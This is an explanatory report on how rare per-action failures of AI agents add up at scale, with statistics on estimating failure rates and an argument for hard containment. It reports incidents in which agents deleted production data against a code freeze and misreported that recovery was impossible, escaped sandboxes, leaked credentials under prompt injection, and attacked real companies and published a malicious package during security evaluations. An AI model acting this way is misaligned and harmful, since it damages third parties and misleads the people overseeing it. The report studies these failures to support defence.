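# Per-action reliability and hard containment for AI agents that act millions of times

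## Why rare failures matter when an agent acts millions of times

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or placing an order. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition, and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use in a sample of almost a million calls from Anthropic's customers. Per-action reliability concerns how often a single action does serious harm. Hard containment means technical limits that prevent an agent from causing a particular harm, whatever the model outputs. Both matter because agents act so often. A failure rate that nobody would notice in one person's work can cause regular damage when a company's agents take ten million actions a month.

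In this report, an action is one step that can change something outside the model, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a request to another program. Reading a file does not count because it changes nothing. A run is one agent's attempt at one task and usually contains many actions.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database while Lemkin had forbidden any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

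By SaaStr's own account, the instructions included eleven separate warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent also wrote that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin had posted that the platform offered no way to enforce one.

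The deletion was possible because development work and the live app shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically give development and live apps separate databases. Replit's documentation now describes a published app as using a production database separate from the one its builder works in.

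The eleven warnings could at best make a deletion less likely. Separating the databases kept an agent doing development work from reaching the live data, so the data's safety no longer depended on the agent following the warnings. SaaStr pointed out that this fix protected the data but did not enforce a code freeze. The case yields no failure rate, because the published accounts describe one deletion but not how many actions Replit's agents took without one.

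### Why an agent's errors differ from a program's bugs

A conventional program follows fixed instructions. If it crashes on 29 February, it will crash on every 29 February until a developer fixes it. The developer can reproduce the crash at will and check that the fix worked.

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An agent built on a language model generates its commands this way, so the same request can produce a correct command a thousand times and a destructive one on the next attempt, even though the software hasn't changed.

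Switching off the random draw does not fully fix this. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set always to take the likeliest token. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition slightly alters the sum, and a server changes that order depending on how many other users' requests it is processing. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the text after that may differ. Both answers were true in this case, but in a shell command the same kind of difference could change a file path.

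Engineers can remove this source of variation by modifying the arithmetic routines. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, although in a speed test on a smaller model the modified version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Repeatable output makes a failure easier to investigate but does much less to prevent one, because an agent doing real work seldom receives exactly the same input twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that rewording an instruction could still change the result, though how much it did so varied widely between models. They also found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years, even though the models had rapidly become more capable.

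Other repeated trials found similar results. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of agents using tools, more than a fifth of paired runs of the same model on the same task had one success and one failure. The agents succeeded in 49.2% of attempts on average, but succeeded in all three attempts only 32.9% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), one strong agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%.

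These experiments measure failure to finish a task, which is common and mostly harmless. They show that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, but they don't measure whether a destructive action occurs once in a thousand steps or once in ten million. If every attempt in *MultiVerse* had the same independent 49.2% chance of success, three successes in a row would occur about 12% of the time, not the 33% reported. Success and failure cluster by model and task, so an average rate can hide circumstances in which failure is far more likely.

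An agent's failures can also go unnoticed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied agents handling simulated airline bookings, where the booking software would carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's written policy forbade. With a small, older model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong and produced no error message. Incident counts include only observed cases of harm, so anyone using them has to allow for cases that nobody observed.

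### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The most damage an agent could do with the access it has is usually called its blast radius. By the company's account, better safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the potential damage has grown as models become more capable and receive more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that level of access was routine by the time the paper was written.

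This claim comes from a developer describing its own products, but its first half has some outside support. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and that most remaining violations were low or moderate in severity. The test used only 26 tasks and a language model as judge, so it can show a drop in common violations but cannot detect very rare ones.

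The standard way to combine the two parts is to multiply them:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

If safeguards halve the probability of a failure and wider access doubles its severity, the expected loss stays the same. Two failures with the same expected loss can also affect whoever bears it very differently. Suppose one action in a thousand causes a failure that costs $50 to fix, and one in ten million causes a failure that costs $500,000. Both average five cents per action, or $500,000 over ten million actions. The $50 failure happens about 10,000 times, so the company will notice it on the first day and fix it. The $500,000 failure happens about once, possibly after a long period in which the agent looked safe. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, separate from their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

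### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic sorts the causes into three groups. The first is user misuse, where a person directs the agent to do something harmful through malice or carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to block. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, to complete a task. The third is outside attack, either on the software around the model or through prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read.

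A failure rate measured on ordinary work covers mainly the agent's own errors. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt. Nobody could have predicted that rate from a record of millions of uneventful actions, because almost none of those actions involved someone trying to cause the harm.

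### Less likely, or out of reach

A company can respond by making harmful actions less likely. Developers can train the model to avoid them. Operators can add a classifier, a second model that judges each proposed action, or ask a person to approve it. Such a check, called a guard, stops a harmful action only with some probability.

The alternative is hard containment. If an agent's environment never holds a password, the agent cannot leak it, whether a careless user, a hidden instruction or the model's own misjudgement would have led it to try. Containment also makes an agent less useful, because an agent that cannot touch the live database cannot repair it. And containment can fail, either through a misconfiguration or because a permitted path gives the agent more access than the designers realised.

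In their booking experiment, Reddy and colleagues enforced the airline's policy with code rather than relying on the agent to follow instructions. They put a short conventional program in front of each tool that could alter a booking. The program read the current record, compared the proposed change with the policy, and either let it proceed or rejected it with a reason. The check is deterministic, so if it covers a forbidden cancellation, it blocks that cancellation on every run. The share of tasks completed correctly also rose, from 29.6% to 42.0%, because agents that hit a rejection sometimes found a permitted way to finish. The guarantee covers only rules that someone has written out exactly, and this version was set to let an action through if the checking code crashed.

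### A running example

Suppose a company's coding agents take 10 million state-changing actions a month, and each action has a one in ten million chance of irreversibly deleting data outside the agent's workspace (the folder it was given to work in). That chance is the per-action failure rate, p, so p = 0.0000001. Both numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The volume is plausible for a large firm. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If an hour of use involved 60 state-changing actions, which is a guess, one developer would account for about 5,200 a month, and it would take roughly 1,900 developers to reach 10 million. At the assumed failure rate, each developer would see such a deletion about once in 160 years on average. The company would average one a month, with none in some months and two or more in others.

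Whether an incident counts depends on how the outcome is worded. The Replit deletion would not count, since the data was recovered, but a case from September 2026 probably would. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relayed a developer's account, since removed from Reddit, of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere on the disk. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The project's stored history was also damaged beyond recovery. The developer is the only source for the story, but the mechanism is ordinary, and at that speed anyone watching would have had little time to intervene.

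The example is simplified because it gives every action the same chance of disaster, while real actions differ enormously in risk. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. If the same share held for the company's 10 million actions, all the risk would come from about 80,000 of them, each with a one in 80,000 chance of disaster. The expected number of deletions would still be one a month, but the company would know which actions to focus on.

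Whoever decides how much freedom these agents get has to answer seven questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does a small failure rate add up to over a month, a year or a whole fleet of agents?
2. How can the company estimate that rate when it has seen few incidents, or none?
3. What can it learn about failures too rare to have appeared in any test or log?
4. How far do human approval and automated review bring the rate down?
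5. What does a technical boundary guarantee, and in what ways does it fail?
6. Which outcomes must the company make impossible, and which is it enough to make unlikely?
7. If incidents become rarer, does that justify loosening the boundary?

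## What a small failure rate adds up to

### Choosing what to count

A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of activity, which a company can count in actions, runs, sessions or days of use. In the running example, one expected deletion among 10 million monthly actions is a rate of one in ten million per action. If a run averages 100 actions (another invented figure), the company has 100,000 runs a month and the rate is one in 100,000 per run. Its 1,900 developers each work about 21 days a month, so the rate is also about one in 40,000 per developer-day. Although "one in ten million" sounds far safer than "one in 40,000", all three rates describe the same risk of one expected deletion a month.

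Per-session rates are harder to convert. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents doing long tasks, defines a session as a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. A session may contain no runs, one or many, and a single run may span several sessions. Converting a per-session rate into a per-run rate therefore requires knowing how people use the product.

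The running example counts actions because a single action can delete the data. But exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, so it should exclude the majority of actions, which could never have deleted anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the 201 events in the log changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message, and both were wrong. The error rate is therefore about 1% if all events are counted, but 100% if only those two are.

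The rate per action can also appear to improve when agents take more actions to do the same work. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If this happened to the company's agents, the extra actions would lower the rate per action, but the company would lose just as much data every month.

In the running example, the exposure is at most about 80,000 irreversible actions a month. Whether an action counts depends on what it can reach. The agent that deleted 48,218 files through Windows folder links was rebuilding a test environment, so a count based on each command's apparent purpose would have missed that deletion. But if the operating system stops an agent from writing outside its workspace, deletions inside the workspace add nothing to the exposure.

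### From one action to a year of actions

Let p be the chance that one action causes the harm and n the number of actions. One action passes harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one says nothing about the outcome of another, all n pass harmlessly with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

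When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. Raising both to the nth power gives an approximation that is easier to use:

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, which is the average over many periods of the same length. In the running example, np is 1 for a month, whether one counts 10 million actions that each have a one in 10 million chance of failure or 80,000 actions that each have a one in 80,000 chance. The chance of at least one deletion in a month is therefore 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. About 37% of months would have no deletions, 37% would have exactly one, 18% would have two and 8% would have three or more.

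| Period | Actions | Expected deletions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 330,000 | 0.03 | 3.2% |
| Week | 2.3 million | 0.23 | 21% |
| Month | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| Quarter | 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| Year | 120 million | 12 | 99.9994% |

When np, the expected number of failures, is well below 1, the chance of at least one failure is close to np. Once np passes 3 or so, that chance is nearly 100%. A company that expects 12 deletions a year and one that expects 120 are both almost certain to have at least one, so the expected number is the better figure to compare.

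The same formula gives the highest per-action rate the company can tolerate. For the chance of any deletion in a year to stay below 1%, np must be below −ln(0.99), which is about 0.01. With 120 million actions, p must then be below roughly 8 in 100 billion, about 1,200 times lower than the assumed rate. If the company doubles its agents' activity, the tolerable rate halves.

The company's target of 8 deletions in 100 billion actions sounds very strict in large part because it is counted per action. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At 60 actions an hour, the guess used in the running example, the company's target allows about five deletions per billion hours of agent use, which is looser than the aviation target. The rate assumed in the example would produce about 6,000.

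These results don't require every action to be equally risky. If each action has its own small probability of failure, np becomes the sum of those probabilities and the answers barely change. Independence is a stronger assumption, and the 63% and 99.9994% figures depend on it. The expected count of 12 deletions a year holds without it, because expected values add whether or not the events are connected.

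### Spoiled tasks and permanent losses

Most research on compounding errors in agents concerns the chance of finishing one long task. If a task takes H steps, each step is correct with probability r, and any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability r^H. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, this falls below one half at 69 steps. In that setting, H covers a single run, and a failure loses only that run's work. The same arithmetic applies to irreversible deletions, but H then includes every exposed action by every agent in the company, and starting a new run doesn't reset the count.

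A spoiled task can also be repaired. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of being corrected at each step, about 60% do. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that catching errors early can matter as much as making fewer of them.

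Real recovery rates vary widely. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. After a first mistake, software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, while agents operating a computer terminal did so 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since tests in software work expose errors and confirm when they are fixed.

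A task can also succeed while the agent does permanent damage. The same study found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved. In one, the disk was full, so the agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A company therefore cannot infer its rate of permanent losses from its task success rate.

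Retrying, the usual remedy for a failed step, can itself have permanent effects, such as making a payment twice. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which a simple retry after a lost confirmation message duplicated the step's external effect in 53% of trials.

Repair can be remarkably effective when nothing becomes final until a check has finished. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

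Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to the model. They repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and they discarded malformed responses, because a formatting error often accompanies faulty reasoning. If a single vote is correct with probability c and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^k)

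With c = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes leaves about one wrong move in 100 million and raises the chance to 99%. The actual system used relatively small models and completed all the moves without an error.

The calculation assumes that the votes are independent and that the correct answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Both assumptions are reasonable in a puzzle with exact rules and a fully described position. They are much less safe for the Windows folder links, where every vote would have come from a model looking at the same misleading folders. If the model makes the same mistake each time it sees a given situation, more votes will add support for the mistake rather than correct it.

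### How independent the errors are

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task in 10,664 runs. The formula r^H fit the decline in success better than two alternative curves in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But the formula requires a constant r, and within long runs the average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

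Success rates fell most on a task where the agent had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts at eight steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would have succeeded in 76% of attempts at sixteen steps, but it succeeded in only 13%. These results show that an error rate measured over short runs can be badly wrong for long ones. They are not direct evidence about rare deletions, because the models in this study are old and their error rates are far higher than one in ten million.

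Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. One explanation is that a mistake leaves behind a false belief or a damaged file that causes the next mistake. Another is that some tasks are hard, so many errors occur in the same runs without causing each other. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting wrong answers into a model's history lowered its later accuracy, which supports the first explanation. Most of the other evidence is observational, and task difficulty may account for part of the pattern.

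Differences between tasks can also make agents appear to become more reliable over time when they haven't. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failing at each step and the other half never fail. The average failure rate at the first step is 5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the rate among the remaining tasks is only about 1%, even though no task has become easier.

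This matters for interpreting measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of tasks an agent can complete. The philosopher Toby Ord first argued that the data fitted a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human, then concluded in 2026 that the rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves alone cannot establish this decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, could produce the same curve.

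Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore treats repeated runs of one model on one task as correlated, which allows their results to vary more widely than those of independent runs. Zhao also ran four experiments in which a model had to carry out either a short sequence of steps or one twice as long. In all four, accuracy on the shared opening steps was lower when the task was longer. So the failure rate of a step may depend on the rest of the task, including parts the agent hasn't reached yet.

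Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, although 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%. Averaging over unequal tasks may also explain this gap. If the projection averages over many models and tasks, it could be as high as 42%, because the reliable model-task pairs still succeed at lengths where the weak ones have all failed.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that independent errors are "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They find an alternative model in the literature, in which a run either goes well or derails badly. Wang and colleagues likewise treat r^H as a baseline and note that dependence between errors can push the true figure well above or below it. *World Model Science* (2026) tested the independence assumption on agents doing retail tasks. Simulated independent errors with the same average rate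 clustered less and produced fewer large bursts than the agents' actual errors.

### What clustering does to the total

Suppose two actions each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 19% if the failures are independent, but only 10% if the two actions always fail together, because the failures then overlap.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a condition under which the same holds for longer sequences. If a step is more likely to succeed when every earlier step has succeeded than it is on average, multiplying the average success rates understates the chance of an error-free run. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering data, the error rate is 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, which gives a long-run average of 4.8%. The runs averaged 28 steps. If errors were independent at the 4.8% rate, 25% of runs of that length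 would be free of error. With the measured dependence between steps, 42% would be.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*, arguing that positively correlated errors make failure on a long task "exponentially worse than the independent case". They correctly show that correlation increases the spread in the number of failed steps, then infer that fewer runs will have no failures. That does not follow, because if the average stays fixed, a larger spread allows more runs with many failures and more with none. Their formula gives at most a 75% chance that both of the paired actions above succeed, while the true figure is 90%. However the failures depend on one another, the chance of at least one is at most np, the sum of the individual chances.

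The study contains evidence of steep decline. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks and compared the results with what r^H would predict. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. Treating long tasks as four times the length of short ones, they predicted that it would complete 33% of them, but it completed 22%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. Six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, which were treated as twice the length of short ones.

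Harder tasks could explain the steep declines even if errors were not correlated. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlated errors, but a run has had little time to accumulate errors by that point. It seems at least as likely that the longest tasks were harder from the start.

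Dependence between mistakes can still do harm. If one mistake causes others that would not otherwise have happened, the average number of mistakes rises, and so does the damage. Even when the average stays fixed, clustering changes how often incidents happen and how large they are. In each row of this table, the running example still averages 12 deletions a year, but they come in bursts of a different size. The bursts are independent of each other.

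| Deletions per burst | Bursts expected per year | Chance of any deletion in a month | Chance of any deletion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 63% | 99.9994% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.0% | 11% |

With bursts of 100, the company would see no deletions in 89% of years. A year without deletions would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and a confidence bound that assumed independent actions would be far too low. A burst could also do more damage than 100 separate deletions, because engineers who can rebuild one lost dataset in a week may be unable to rebuild 100 at once, particularly if the lost data includes the copies they would have restored from.

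When a single cause makes many things fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A company's agents are exposed to this because they usually share a model, instructions and many tools. A faulty model update can raise every agent's failure rate at once. Agents can also affect one another, as in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack. In research that Wang and colleagues review, malicious text placed in shared files reached 60–80% of the agents over up to eight handoffs.

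Anthropic came close to creating such a cause by accident. After the exercise in which a malicious prompt made Claude Code send out cloud credentials, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A company can limit the size of a burst by giving a new model or instruction to a small share of its agents first, such as 1%. This doesn't change the new version's failure rate, but if the new version turns out to be destructive, fewer deletions can happen before somebody notices.

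### One hundred attempts at prompt injection

Prompt injection offers a check on the formula because testers report success rates for both single and repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can adjust each try based on earlier ones. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would give a chance of at least one success in 100 attempts of 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

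Rounding alone could explain the gap, so the gap does not show that the attempts are positively correlated. A rate given as "roughly 0.1%" could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9% over 100 independent attempts. The measured 5–6% is within that range and corresponds to a single-attempt rate of 0.05–0.06%.

Even a precise single-attempt success rate would not explain why repeated attempts succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. If some targets are much harder to break than others, repeated attempts succeed less often than predicted, because many are wasted on targets that will never break. An attacker who learns from failed attempts raises the success rate. These two effects can cancel out, so a result that matched the formula would not prove that the attempts were independent.

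The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an earlier model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100 in a Gray Swan benchmark. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100, and rounding can't explain differences that large.

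A simple mixture of two kinds of target reproduces all three results closely. If attacks never succeed on 37% of the targets, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the predicted success rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Three data points cannot confirm this explanation, and the vulnerability of real targets surely varies more gradually. But the fit shows that the attempts on any given target could be fully independent, and that differences between targets could account for the whole gap. A defender would then gain more from finding and fixing the weak 63% than from a small improvement everywhere.

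Newer results are better but can't be analyzed as fully. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in another Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, about 13% would succeed within 100 attempts. The figure would be lower if some targets were weaker than others, and could be higher if the attacker learned quickly.

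The company also can't estimate its exposure to attacks from its own activity, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make and where. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that any malicious web page fools one in a thousand of the agents that read it, or that one page in a thousand fools every agent that reads it. In the second case, an attacker who found such a page could reuse it wherever many of the company's agents would read it.

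## Estimating a failure rate from few or no incidents

The running example assumed a failure rate of one in ten million. A real company would have to estimate the rate from its own record, which consists of the number of actions its agents took and the number of deletions that somebody noticed. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Define the event precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened.
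2. Fix the exposure by deciding which actions or runs were opportunities for the event. This should happen before anyone knows the count, because it is easy to find a flattering denominator afterwards.
3. Count the incidents. Several failures with one cause count as one, with their size recorded separately.
4. Calculate the range of rates compatible with the count.
5. Correct for incidents that nobody noticed.

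Only the calculation of the range involves much mathematics, but a mistake in any other step can change the answer far more.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agents take n independent actions without an incident. As before, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−np), so the record becomes less likely as p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

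e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent takes n actions with no incidents, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% bound means that any higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since that claim would require a prior view of which rates are plausible.

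After one month without incidents, the company's upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10 million, three times the rate assumed in the example. A month is too short to show more, since 37% of months would have no incidents at the assumed rate. Whether the company counts all its actions or only the irreversible ones, a period without incidents is compatible with an average of up to three incidents per period of that length.

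| Clean record | Actions | Upper bound on expected deletions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 million | 36 |
| 1 year | 120 million | 3 |
| 10 years | 1.2 billion | 0.3 |
| 300 years | 36 billion | 0.01 |

To show that it meets its target of a 1% chance of any deletion in a year, the company needs the record in the last row, about 36 billion actions without a deletion. That number is 3 divided by the tolerable rate (more exactly, 8.4 in 100 billion). Running more agents would not shorten the 300 years, because the tolerable rate per action falls as activity rises. Pooling records would help, because 300 similar companies that each had a clean year with the same agent would together have the 36 billion actions.

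If deletions came in bursts of 100, the company could have a year with none and still average as many as three bursts, or 300 deletions, a year.

### Intervals for small counts

When there have been a few incidents, the same reasoning also gives a lower limit. If incidents are independent and the expected number is μ, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k incidents is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the μ at which the observed count or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the μ at which that count or more would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives rates.

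| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected number | 95% upper bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 |

The values in the last column are lower than the top of the interval because they put the whole 5% chance of error on one side. They are the right values for someone who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be.

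The number of incidents determines how precise the estimate is. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 incidents. At one deletion a month, the company would need eight years to collect that many, and it would presumably have changed its agents long before then.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

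All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's machine to retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. The models also ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, since the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

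In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model continued after recognising in its written reasoning that the company was real.

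In another, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It created an email account, registered with PyPI and published a malicious package under the missing name. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used the credentials it captured there to get further into the company's systems.

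In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the incident's transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The first search had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others of similar severity.

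In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and biased towards explaining away evidence that the internet was real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

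### Choosing the numerator and denominator

The first review found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs. The four Opus 4.7 runs had a common cause, the shared name, so three is a better count than six. The Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.62 to 8.8, or 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs. The table compares this rate with the rates from other ways of counting the same events.

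| What is counted | Count | Denominator | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the first review | 3 | 141,006 runs | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Affected runs in the first review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incidents in transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 9.2 million | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Incidents in all scanned transcripts | 4 | 481 million | 0.0008 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |

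The rate in the last row is about 2,600 times lower than the rate in the first, even though the last row includes one more incident. The 481 million transcripts included training runs, tests unrelated to security, and separate logs for the assistants that an agent sometimes starts. Searching all of them is a good way to look for missed incidents, but their total is a poor denominator for the failure rate because in most of them Claude had no task that involved attacking anyone.

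Even 141,006 may be too large a denominator. Anthropic chose runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but all four incidents came from exercises built by one supplier. In those exercises, the prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs that shared these conditions. For the exercise with the unlucky company name, it would be the number of times Opus 4.7 attempted that exercise. If it made ten attempts (an invented figure), the failure rate in that situation was 40%. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

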